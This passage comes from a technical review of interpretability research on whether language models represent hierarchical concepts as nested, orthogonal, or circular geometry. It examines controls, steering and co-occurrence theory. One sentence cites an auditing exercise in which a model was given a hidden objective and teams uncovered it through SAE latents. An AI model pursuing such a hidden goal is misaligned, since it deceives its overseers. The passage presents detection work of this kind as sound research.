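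The invented categories are a more serious problem. Random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and whitening makes typical pairs of output vectors nearly orthogonal too. If all the whitened vectors have the same length, the average squared cosine over all pairs is 1 divided by the number of dimensions. A typical cosine in Gemma-2B is then about 0.02, whether or not the model has learned anything. A few random vectors in such a space also almost never lie on a common line or plane, so they form a simplex by chance.

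Near-orthogonality between words does not immediately give the theorem's equation, however, because the equation concerns the refinement and not the child's complete vector. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, gives a formula for two vectors of equal length whose cosine is ρ:

cosine(parent, child − parent) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

If the parent and child are orthogonal, ρ is 0 and the cosine is −0.71, far from the zero that the theorem predicts. For the cosine to be zero, the two vectors must share a component. In an invented hierarchy, that component comes from the words that the categories have in common.

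The critics' own example illustrates this once we correct an error in it. The example has six tokens, a to f, whose output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". The printed version uses the sum a + b + c as the vector for "blegg". The dot product of "blegg" with "lant minus blegg" is then 1 − 3 = −2, but the equation requires zero. If "blegg" is instead the average, (a + b + c)/3, its dot products with "lant" and with itself are both ⅓, so the difference is zero. The critics are therefore right that a made-up hierarchy can satisfy the theorem's equation exactly.

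### Why shared words are enough

The same calculation works for categories of any size. Let a parent have N words, of which n also belong to the child, and let all the output vectors have length 1 and be at right angles. Represent each category by the average of its words, with p for the parent and c for the child. Then:

p·p = N/N² = 1/N

c·p = n/(nN) = 1/N

(c − p)·p = 0

The equation holds because every word in the child's average is also in the parent's, whatever the words mean. It would hold even for vectors that were not orthogonal, if they all had the same length and every pair had the same dot product. In an appendix, Park and colleagues show that it holds with high probability for random vectors.

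For real words, the dot product c·p is the average position of the child's words along the parent's vector, and p·p is the average position of all the parent's words. The two are equal only if mammals lie, on average, as far along the "animal" vector as animals in general. If typical mammals were further along it than typical insects, the cosine for "mammal" would be positive and the cosine for "insect" negative. This could easily be true of a real model, so the theorem is worth testing if one can remove the effect of shared words.

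### What the controls show

The critics examined the version that won a prize at a workshop in the summer of 2024. One of its authors agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and Park and colleagues added three controls in a revision that October. The published critique does not address these controls.

Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between the parent and the "refinement" then moved far from zero, which they took as evidence that the original result was not a by-product of high dimensions. Gangloff's formula undermines this conclusion because it gives a cosine of about −0.71 for unrelated vectors of equal length, even if they are random. The control would therefore have come out the same way in a model with no semantic structure. The control does show that the critics' explanation based on high dimensions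 is incomplete without the shared words.

Park and colleagues next shuffled the output vectors among the words but kept the category lists unchanged. When they used all the words in each category, the cosines stayed close to zero. This result agrees with the derivation above and supports much of the critics' case, because it shows that near-zero cosines from complete word lists are not evidence that the model represents a hierarchy.

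**Independent samples.** The most informative control uses a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so the child's sample is no longer a subset of the parent's. Suppose the child has 100 words and the parent has 200, including those 100. The samples contain 70 and 140 words. A given child word has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of being in both, so about 49 words overlap. With orthogonal vectors of length 1 and plain averages:

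p·p = 1/140 ≈ 0.0071

c·p = 49/(70 × 140) = 0.0050

c·c = 1/70 ≈ 0.0143

The dot product of the refinement with the parent is now 0.0050 − 0.0071 = −0.0021. The squared length of the refinement is 0.0143 + 0.0071 − 2 × 0.0050 = 0.0114. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives a cosine of about −0.24.

This simplifies the paper's estimator, which also accounts for how the words in a category vary. The two methods should give similar results for shuffled vectors, which vary about equally in all directions. Park and colleagues, discussing this control, also describe a cosine of −0.2 as highly nontrivial in a space of this size. With the real output vectors, the cosines stayed close to zero. Shared words alone can't explain that difference, so the critics' argument does not refute the published result.

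The control is less sensitive when the child is a small part of the parent. If the child has a tenth of the parent's words, the same calculation gives −0.10 for shuffled vectors. A near-zero result for such a child is therefore weaker evidence than one for a child with half the parent's words.

### How much of the hierarchy remains

Even a clear pass on the 70% test can't establish that the child has a meaningful refinement of its own, because the test detects a component shared by the parent's words. If the 200 words of the parent in the earlier example share one direction that accounts for a tenth of each vector's squared length, and the rest of each vector is random, the expected cosine changes from −0.24 to −0.06. This result is the same for any 100 of the 200 words chosen as the child, so a random half of the animals would come close to passing, just as mammals do.

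The held-out test has a similar limitation because it compares members of a category with random words from the whole vocabulary. Held-out mammals would score well even on a "mammal" vector that contained only the "animal" component. A more direct test would be to project held-out mammals and other held-out animals onto the refinement and see whether it separates them.

The similarities between siblings are better evidence for the lower levels of the tree. Park and colleagues found that the cosine between two category vectors broadly follows their distance in WordNet. For example, "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, as expected if both contain the "animal" vector. After shuffling, the similarity between siblings disappeared, while the cosines between parents and children remained high because those categories share words. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language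 Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used a stricter control and found that shuffling words within a single small tree weakens the match with WordNet. However, they also reproduced the near-orthogonality from word co-occurrence alone.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, also looked for evidence that whitening alone could not produce. In three models, they used word translations among four Germanic and four Romance languages to estimate directions for 28 contrasts, each between two languages. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They acknowledged that whitening in high dimensions could cause this and concentrated on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages.

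They also found that the languages within a family form a simplex roughly orthogonal to the family's vector. This is less convincing evidence of nesting, because the Germanic word set contains the words of all four Germanic languages, and shared words alone could produce the orthogonality. Adding the language vectors to the context changed the log-odds systematically but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

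The evidence for Gemma-2B therefore supports an approximate version of the nested geometry. Words in a category share a component that is also present in words not used to estimate it, related categories share more than distant ones, and parents are nearly orthogonal to refinements even when the two are estimated from different words. The exact right angles in the theorem are an idealisation, and the existence of simplices adds almost no support for the geometry.

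These results apply only to the output vocabulary, where each word has the same vector in every context. The whitening step relies on the covariance of these output vectors. Park and colleagues leave open how to measure angles in a model's internal layers, where SAEs usually operate. For SAEs, they recommend looking for the "animal" vector and the refinements instead of complete concept vectors, but refinements would be easier to separate only if the internal layers have a similar geometry.

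## Hierarchy in hidden layers, and where it comes from

In a hidden layer, the activation for a word depends on its context, so nesting could appear in the output vocabulary but be missing from the activations. Even if hidden layers contain nesting, the network may not use it. For example, a researcher might be able to read "mammal" from the activation for "dolphin" even though the model doesn't use that information to answer questions about dolphins.

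### Reading a parent from its child's activation

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested both points on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They assembled hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The largest has almost 28,000 places, each belonging to a country, a region and a continent. Many names, such as "Babe Ruth", take up several tokens, which the output-vocabulary method can't handle. For each model, the researchers kept only the relations it got right in a multiple-choice test, so missing knowledge could not explain a failure to find the parent.

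Their method approximates part of the model's own computation with a linear map. Take a prompt that asks for the parent of Tokyo. Let s be the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer, and let o be the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B these are layers 12 and 21 of 32. The layers in between compute o from s in a complicated way, but close to a given s the relationship is roughly linear:

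o ≈ Ws + b

The researchers calculate W and b for eight training examples and average them. They then invert the map to turn each parent into a direction in the earlier layer. An exact inverse would amplify noise, so they use an approximate inverse, W†, that keeps only the strongest dimensions of W (160 of 4,096 in this model). The direction for a parent is the average of W†(o − b) over examples with that parent, scaled to length 1. To identify a child's parent, they pick the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

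The same directions allow steering. To move Paris from France to Germany, the researchers change the activation h at the last token of "Paris" in every layer:

h becomes h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

Here v is a parent's direction and β sets the strength, which is 0.085 for Llama 3.1 8B. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

Sakata and colleagues fitted the map on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. They compared the map with a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) and with the plain average of the children's activations. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains.

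| Source of the parent's direction | Parent read correctly | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear map | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The classifier even had an advantage, because its training data included some of the test examples. The linear map gave the best results for reading parents in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and for steering in 18.

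As a control, the researchers gave every test child a wrong parent from the same level of the hierarchy. Accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018, depending on the model. The control is less informative than this drop suggests, because a large drop was certain. A method that picks the right parent 75% of the time can agree with a wrong one at most 25% of the time.

The control for steering is more useful, because it shows that the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the difference between the two parents with a random direction of the same length, the success rate was 0.0014 on Llama 3.1 8B and below 0.014 on the other models.

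A success rate of 0.56 still overstates how much control the edit gives, because an edit succeeds if the new parent scores higher than the old one, even if it isn't the model's top answer. In a related test, the new parent became the top answer in 31% of cases, up from 1% without the edit. The edits also had side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied an edit meant for one pair of parents to the child of a third parent, the model got 21% of its previously correct answers wrong.

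### Why readable does not mean used

On examples that all four models could answer, reading accuracy was often much higher than steering success. For research topics, Llama 3.1 8B had a reading accuracy of 0.53 but a steering success of only 0.12. Qwen3 14B had a reading accuracy of 0.80 for organisms and 0.85 for people, but its steering success was 0.12 for organisms and 0.25 for people.

Suppose, for example, that two entries of an activation are both 1 for mammals and 0 for other animals, and that the next layer uses only the second. A probe that uses the first entry always identifies mammals correctly, but changing that entry has no effect on the output. The first entry might even represent fur instead, and a probe for "mammal" would still be right about most animals.

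Failed steering, on the other hand, doesn't prove that a network doesn't use the information, because the edit may come too late. When Sakata and colleagues edited only layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded in 40% of cases, but the rate was 4% for layers 12 to 21 and 0.2% for layers 21 to 30. By the middle layers, the model has probably already copied the relevant information from the child's name to later tokens, so editing the name has little effect.

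Steering success also depends on the wording of the prompt. On the full set of research topics that Llama 3.1 8B could answer, steering succeeded in 33% of cases with a multiple-choice question and 57% with a plain sentence of the form "X is a Y". For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 32% and 60%. The poor results for research topics are therefore partly due to the prompt wording.

Reading also carries over between domains better than steering does. A single map for all five domains read 66% of parents correctly on Llama 3.1 8B but steered only 36%, while using one map per domain raised these figures to 72% and 51%. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions that affect the model's answers lie in largely separate subspaces for different domains. If so, a researcher can't expect to find one set of directions that means "go up a level" for places, people and animals alike.

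Further training can also change how much a hierarchy affects a model's answers. In Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the two Llama models, accuracy was only 0.04 to 0.05 lower, but steering success was 0.07 to 0.10 lower. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares language models with models that have also learned from images, and draws a similar distinction between having taxonomic knowledge and using it.

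### Editing a country and checking the continent

If a network stores a hierarchy and not just a list of labels, changing a place's country should sometimes change its continent. Changing Tokyo's country from Japan to France should also move it from Eastern Asia to Western Europe and from Asia to Europe, while changing it from Japan to China should leave the region and continent unchanged. Sakata and colleagues made such edits using only the directions for countries, then asked the model about each level separately.

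For places in Llama 3.1 8B, when the edit should have changed all three levels, the new country scored higher than the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. When the region or continent should have stayed the same, it remained the top answer in 85% of cases. Without any edit, the new labels hardly ever scored higher than the old ones.

It is odd that the continent changed more often than the country. The researchers asked about the same places at every level, so for at least a third of the places the new continent overtook the old one although the new country did not. The model can't have inferred those continents from a changed answer about the country. Nested geometry offers an explanation. If we ignore regions, "France" is "Europe" plus a refinement and "Japan" is "Asia" plus a refinement, so

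France − Japan = (Europe − Asia) + (refinement for France − refinement for Japan)

and the edit moves the continent directly. If "France" and "Europe" had separate directions at right angles, as in the independent-directions model, swapping the countries would leave the continent's direction untouched.

This is good evidence that the directions for countries on the same continent have something in common. It does not test the geometric equation, because Sakata and colleagues did not measure the angle between parents and refinements. The effect is also uneven. For research topics in the same model, edits that should have changed three levels never changed the direct parent and changed the top level in only 17% of cases.

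### Right angles in image and language models

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They studied 25 image models and 19 language models, represented each concept by the average over its members, and whitened the results. They took parent and child concepts from WordNet and, as a control, replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept.

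| Cosine between | With the true parent | With a random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Refinement and parent | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Refinements of two siblings | −0.30 | 0.73 |

These values persisted across layers. They are very close to 0.71, 0 and −0.33, the cosines for a family with four evenly spread children whose refinements are as long as the parent.

As with the word categories, however, averaging can produce much of this pattern. If four unrelated children are represented by orthogonal vectors of length 1 and the parent is their average, the cosine between a child and the parent is 0.5, each refinement is exactly orthogonal to the parent, and any two refinements have a cosine of −0.33. The last two values match the pattern even though the children are unrelated. If the members of a parent concept include the members of its children, averaging has the same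 effect in the real data.

Only the first number then depends on what the model has learned. In a family of four, it rises from 0.5 to 0.72 only if the siblings have a cosine of about 0.36 with one another. The safest conclusion from the table is therefore that siblings share a component. The random control doesn't change this conclusion, because any two orthogonal vectors of equal length give −0.71. Nguyen and colleagues also found that refinements of image concepts are nearly orthogonal to their parents, but they compute each parent as the average of its children.

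An untrained network makes a better comparison. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) scores how well the image vectors of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, fit the WordNet hierarchy. A lower score means a better fit. The paper uses disjoint splits of the data, which should reduce the effect of shared members. Trained CLIP scored 2.95 on the true hierarchy and about 33 on shuffled ones. The same network with random weights scored about 28 on the true hierarchy and 57 on shuffled ones. Most of the fit therefore comes from training, but even the untrained network fits the true hierarchy better than a shuffled one, presumably because related things tend to look alike.

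Angles don't show whether a network has a feature that fires for a whole category. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such features in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. For each of the model's 40 layers, they trained a separate SAE with 12,288 latents on the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. They listed the ImageNet classes on which each latent fired and found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them. The latent's score is the share of ImageNet classes in that category that make it fire. A latent that fires on orcas and grey whales, the only whales among the 1,000 classes, scores 1 for "whale".

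At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on a mixture of unrelated ones. The best exception fired on seven species of bird, about 12% of the bird classes. At layer 36, 90 latents covered a category of two or more classes completely, including whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. (One sentence in the paper's discussion attributes the stronger alignment to early layers, but this contradicts the results.)

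Ninety latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, but the measure is strict. A latent that fires on every whale and one ship gets a very low score. Olson and colleagues did not compare the count with a shuffled taxonomy, and whales also look alike, so some of these latents may respond to appearance rather than category. The absence of categories in early layers also means little, because the class token there contains almost no information about the image. This is compatible with the right angles that Shang and colleagues found throughout their models, because averaging would produce right angles even in a layer with little information.

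Shang and colleagues also compared different models. They rotated one language model's vectors to match another's as closely as possible and found that the difference between two concepts, such as "dog" minus "cat", pointed in nearly the same direction in both, with an average cosine of 0.91. The average was 0.73 between two image models and 0.49 between an image model and a language model. In an equivalent test with individual inputs, untrained models scored close to zero. Models with different designs and training methods are unlikely to agree this well by chance, which suggests that much of the structure comes from the data.

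### How word statistics produce a tree

Nava and Wyart explain how text could produce a nested geometry. Their theory starts from a measure of how often two words appear near each other:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than they would by chance. Its value is never more than 2.

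They calculated M from English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight. On average, M falls steeply with the distance d between two words, which is the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. An exponential curve fits well:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings, 0.05 at three steps and 0.01 at four. Individual pairs vary around these averages, but in the theory, M depends only on distance.

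The link to geometry comes from word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" example. Earlier work had shown that the vectors it learns are approximately those whose dot products reproduce M. The main axes of these vectors are therefore the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word so that multiplying by M only rescales the numbers, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Words spread out further along axes with larger eigenvalues.

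Nava and Wyart illustrate this with a tree of seven words. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish".

Suppose we assign +1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to every other word, then multiply by M. "Bird" receives f(0) from itself and −f(2) from "fish", which makes 1.80, and "fish" receives −1.80. "Animal" is one step from both, so it receives f(1) − f(1) = 0, and every other word is also equally far from both and receives 0. Multiplying by M scales every value by 1.80, so this contrast is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80.

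In the contrast between the two main branches, "animal" has a value of 0.45, "bird" and "fish" have 0.39, the plant words have the corresponding negative values, and "organism" has 0. "Animal" receives positive contributions from itself and both of its children, and only small negative ones from the distant plant words. These add up to 1.21, which is 2.71 times its original value, and the other words' values grow by the same factor. The broad contrast has a larger eigenvalue because the words within each branch reinforce one another.

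| Axis | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: all seven words are on the same side | 3.47 |
| 2 | Animal, bird and fish from plant, flower and tree | 2.71 |
| 3 | Bird from fish | 1.80 |
| 4 | Flower from tree | 1.80 |

Because the last two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of those two axes within their plane fits equally well. In real data, a single axis may therefore mix "bird against fish" with "flower against tree".

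Nava and Wyart proved that the same order holds for every complete binary tree in which M is positive and decreases with distance. Apart from axes that only separate one level of the tree from another, each axis contrasts the two sides of one branching point. The main contrast at a higher branching point never has a smaller eigenvalue than one further down. Nava and Wyart also extended the proof to regular trees with more than two branches at each branching point. The order holds only approximately for irregular trees, which are common in WordNet.

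The result resembles nested geometry. "Bird" and "fish" have the same coordinate on the animal–plant axis and opposite coordinates on a perpendicular axis, so each is the sum of a shared part and a part that distinguishes it from the other.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory beyond one example, Nava and Wyart looked for complete binary trees of 15 words in WordNet. They found 21 suitable root words and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. For every tree, they measured the overlap between the space spanned by the top k predicted axes and the space spanned by the top k actual axes. The overlap is 1 if the two spaces are identical and averages k/15 if they are unrelated.

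Both word2vec vectors and the whitened output vectors of Gemma-2B overlapped with the prediction much more than shuffled words did. For Gemma, the match also held without whitening, whereas the right angles that Park and colleagues found disappeared when they left the vectors unscaled.

In the middle hidden layers of Gemma-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was above the shuffled baselines but far smaller than for the output vectors. The researchers gave the models single words such as "Animal" with no surrounding text and did not try other layers, so a better test might find a stronger match. So far, the theory is well supported for word vectors but only weakly supported for the activations that SAEs usually analyse.

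Nava and Wyart also applied the estimator of Park and colleagues to artificial vectors built from the exponential curve alone, without any language model. They used a separate random 70% of the words for each category, as in the most informative of the earlier controls. The refinements were again nearly orthogonal to their parents, and substituting random parents destroyed the pattern.

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from what a concept vector should do. The artificial vectors have roughly the same angles, although nothing required them to behave like concept vectors. Right angles in Gemma's vocabulary are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies, because a model that had learned only which words appear together would have them too.

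The invented categories had no hierarchy behind them, but the exponential curve has WordNet distances built into it. If this objection is right, the hierarchy is a real property of text, and models acquire it by learning word statistics. Models could still use a hierarchy learned this way, and the steering experiments of Sakata and colleagues suggest that they sometimes do.

The theory gives right angles for categories but not for single words. From the curve, the dot product of "bird" minus "animal" with "animal" is f(1) − f(0) = −1.40, a cosine of −0.60. The cosine approaches zero only when the vector for "animal" combines many words for animals. A researcher who uses the vector for the word "animal" as the parent feature will therefore not find the predicted right angle.

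Second, distance in a tree is the same in both directions. M doesn't record that every bird is an animal while many animals are not birds, so the theory can explain angles between vectors but not why one feature fires only when another does. Other patterns of co-occurrence also produce clusters and cycles instead of trees.

### Why broad distinctions come first

The eigenvalues also bear on the order in which a network learns. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked this out in a mathematical theory of semantic development, published in 2019. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear operations, for which one can solve the equations of learning exactly. In such a network, each contrast in the training data develops separately. If s is the strength of a contrast in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned so far, then

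rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. It then levels off as it approaches s.

We can apply this equation to the organism tree by using the tree's eigenvalues as the strengths. If both contrasts start at 0.01, the network has learned half of "animal against plant" (s = 2.71) after 1.03τ and half of "bird against fish" (s = 1.80) after 1.44τ. Between those times, it separates animals from plants fairly well but still confuses birds with fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli offered this as an explanation of why children also learn broad categories before narrow ones.

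Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied the idea to language models, which learn by predicting the next word. Their matrix records which words ever follow which contexts in the training text. One small artificial data set contained sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is…", each completed with a suitable plant or animal. The strongest contrast in the matrix separated plants such as "apple" and "tulip" from animals such as "dog" and "shark". The next strongest separated mammals from other animals.

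Categories in this data set correspond to combinations of contrasts. Items on one particular side of the first contrast are animals, animals on a particular side of the second are mammals, and mammals on a particular side of the fourth are members of the cat family. Each extra condition narrows the category, so nested categories arise from a flat set of perpendicular axes. This resembles the flat dictionary of refinements, except that an axis has two meaningful ends, whereas an SAE latent is either zero or positive.

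Zhao and Thrampoulidis derived the order of learning under simplified conditions. They let the vector for each context vary freely, while a real model has to compute it from the words. They also used a squared-error loss, which is not the usual loss for language models.

These theories are also limited in the number of features they cover. In the linear account, as in the toy models without a ReLU, a space with d dimensions holds only the d strongest contrasts and loses the rest, which are mostly the finest distinctions. The theories can therefore explain why networks separate animals from plants early and clearly, but not how a network would arrange the far more numerous narrow features that it can only store in superposition.

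## Features that do not form a tree

The evidence for nesting comes largely from categories such as animals and places, which people already arrange in trees. Other concepts, such as language and gender, vary independently of each other, so they suit the independent-directions model. Still others form circles or curves, which neither model describes well.

### Concepts that vary separately

The most direct evidence for independent directions comes from Park, Choe and Veitch, who tested 27 contrasts in the output layer of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The contrasts included male to female, singular to plural, lower case to upper case and English to French. For each, they took pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen", and averaged the differences between their output vectors to get a direction. They then compared each pair's difference with a direction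 computed from the other pairs. For 26 of the 27 contrasts, the pairs matched the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, including one for verb forms and one for languages. Some of the overlap in the language block can come from contrasts that share a language. If the vectors for French, German and Spanish (f, g and s) are orthogonal and have length 1, the contrasts g − f and s − f still have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −f.

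This near-orthogonality is fairly weak evidence. Park, Choe and Veitch chose the inner product so that separable concepts would be orthogonal, although they computed it from the whole vocabulary rather than the 27 contrasts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also applies its objection about high dimensions to this paper, and LLaMA-2's vectors have twice as many dimensions as Gemma-2B's. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Claims about angles depend on that choice.

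The effects on the model's predictions are better evidence. The French–Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male–female direction did not. Adding the male–female vector to a context raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. After "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". Adding the vector can therefore change the gender of the predicted word without affecting its capitalization, as the independent-directions model requires.

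However, each direction is a difference between words, and subtraction removes whatever the words share. If French and Spanish both contain a vector for Romance languages, that vector cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Orthogonal directions are therefore compatible with nesting. The test also works only for concepts that have suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair of words can differ in several concepts at once.

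Even separable concepts can overlap. Marinov and colleagues found that the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separates French passages from Spanish ones, although it involves neither language. They describe languages as "largely separable but not independent".

The success of flat dictionaries is another argument for the independent-directions model. SAEs with no built-in hierarchy have produced many latents that people can interpret, and some have been useful in practice. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, cite an exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to find it. One team quickly found it by checking which latents fired when the model behaved in potentially concerning ways, then looking for training data that activated the same latents.

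Interpretable latents are a good reason to use flat dictionaries, but they are weaker evidence about how features are related. An SAE expresses every activation as a sum of directions, whatever structure the activations have. A "dog" latent would be just as easy to interpret if "dog" were nested in "animal". Shi and colleagues also report near-normal scores for barely trained SAEs, which weakens the evidence further.

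### When interference helps

In the main toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features fire independently, and interference is noise that the ReLU has to remove. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of autoencoder on features with realistic correlations. Each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in a passage and 0 otherwise. The words are the 10,000 most frequent in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. The autoencoder compresses these 10,000 values into a much smaller space, such as one with 200 or 800 dimensions, and then reconstructs them.

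Interference can help when two features always fire together. Suppose both are represented by the same vector, of length 1/√2, in a one-dimensional space. When both are present at strength 1, the activation is 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2, and the reading for each feature is 1/√2 × √2 = 1. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature. One dimension is therefore enough to read both features exactly, without a ReLU.

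This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two directions add up to 1, whereas those of two separate directions of length 1 add up to 2. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement. The disadvantage is that when only one of the two features is present, the model's output is ½ for both.

Correlations between real words are weaker, and the trained autoencoder combines helpful interference with filtering. It reconstructs "Beatles" very poorly when that is the only word present. In real passages, the explained variance for "Beatles" is above 0.5, and the surrounding words improve its reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contain it. When similar words appear without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU suppress the false reading.

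Words that occur together can end up with similar directions. Prieto and colleagues found that, with 200 dimensions, words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when they added weight decay. Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated features at right angles, but their features were artificial and correlated in pairs. Merging such a pair would have made its members indistinguishable. In text, many words share the same patterns of variation, so a network can compress them with less loss.

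The autoencoder arranged the twelve months in a circle, in calendar order. "January", for example, occurs with "December" and "February" more often than with "August". "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they usually occur with. "December" therefore contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", but if all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel.

No tree can reproduce distances around a circle. There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. In a tree, if we add the distances within the two pairs for each split, the two largest of the three totals are always equal. For January, April, July and October, with distances measured in months around the calendar, the totals are 6, 6 and 12, so the two largest differ.

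Nava and Wyart explain trees in word vectors by a similar mechanism, which can produce either a tree or a circle depending on how words co-occur. Words form a circle when how often they co-occur depends on their distance around the calendar.

The geometry also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on 12 artificial features with circular correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. In the Wikipedia experiment, the months became nearly orthogonal at a size where the Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

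These results come from a simple autoencoder, so it is hard to know how much of the mechanism carries over to language models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether networks filter interference out or use it constructively.

### Circles that models compute with

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models use circles to calculate, which suggests that a circle of months is not just a by-product of compression.

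A feature with several dimensions is called irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location. "Breed of dog" could split into separate breeds, only one of which is active at a time. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, depend on each other, since if one is 1, the other must be 0.

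Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping an SAE's latents according to the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, then examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

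They then asked two newer models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circles, they moved the activation for the starting day or month to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of that activation with an average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has circles but answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

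The days of the week fit a one-level tree, with "day of the week" as the parent and the seven days as its children, but the tree doesn't record their order. The table compares the cosines between the days' refinements when they form a regular simplex with those when they form a circle.

| Days apart | Simplex | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.90 |

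Both arrangements can satisfy the geometric equation for nesting, which only requires each refinement to be at right angles to its parent. A method that recorded only parents and children would therefore lose the order that the models use to add days. The circle in Mistral also has meaningful positions between the days. "Very late on Monday" is shifted towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

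Some geometric structures don't depend on correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to state the direction from one US city to another, and each pair of cities appeared only once. The network learned a map because the task required one. Linear probes could read the coordinates of cities not used to fit the probes, with an explained variance of 0.98. When the researchers removed everything except the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22%.

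### One curve, many latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found other curved features in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age and colour. (A manifold here is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface.) When they moved activations gradually along these shapes, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

They still describe an activation as a sum, as the linear representation hypothesis does, but each active feature contributes a point on its own curve or surface, with a straight direction as the simplest case. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) similarly describes activations as a sum of nearly orthogonal shapes, only some of which are straight. Neither description arranges features into parents and children, but both allow more structure than a list of separate directions.

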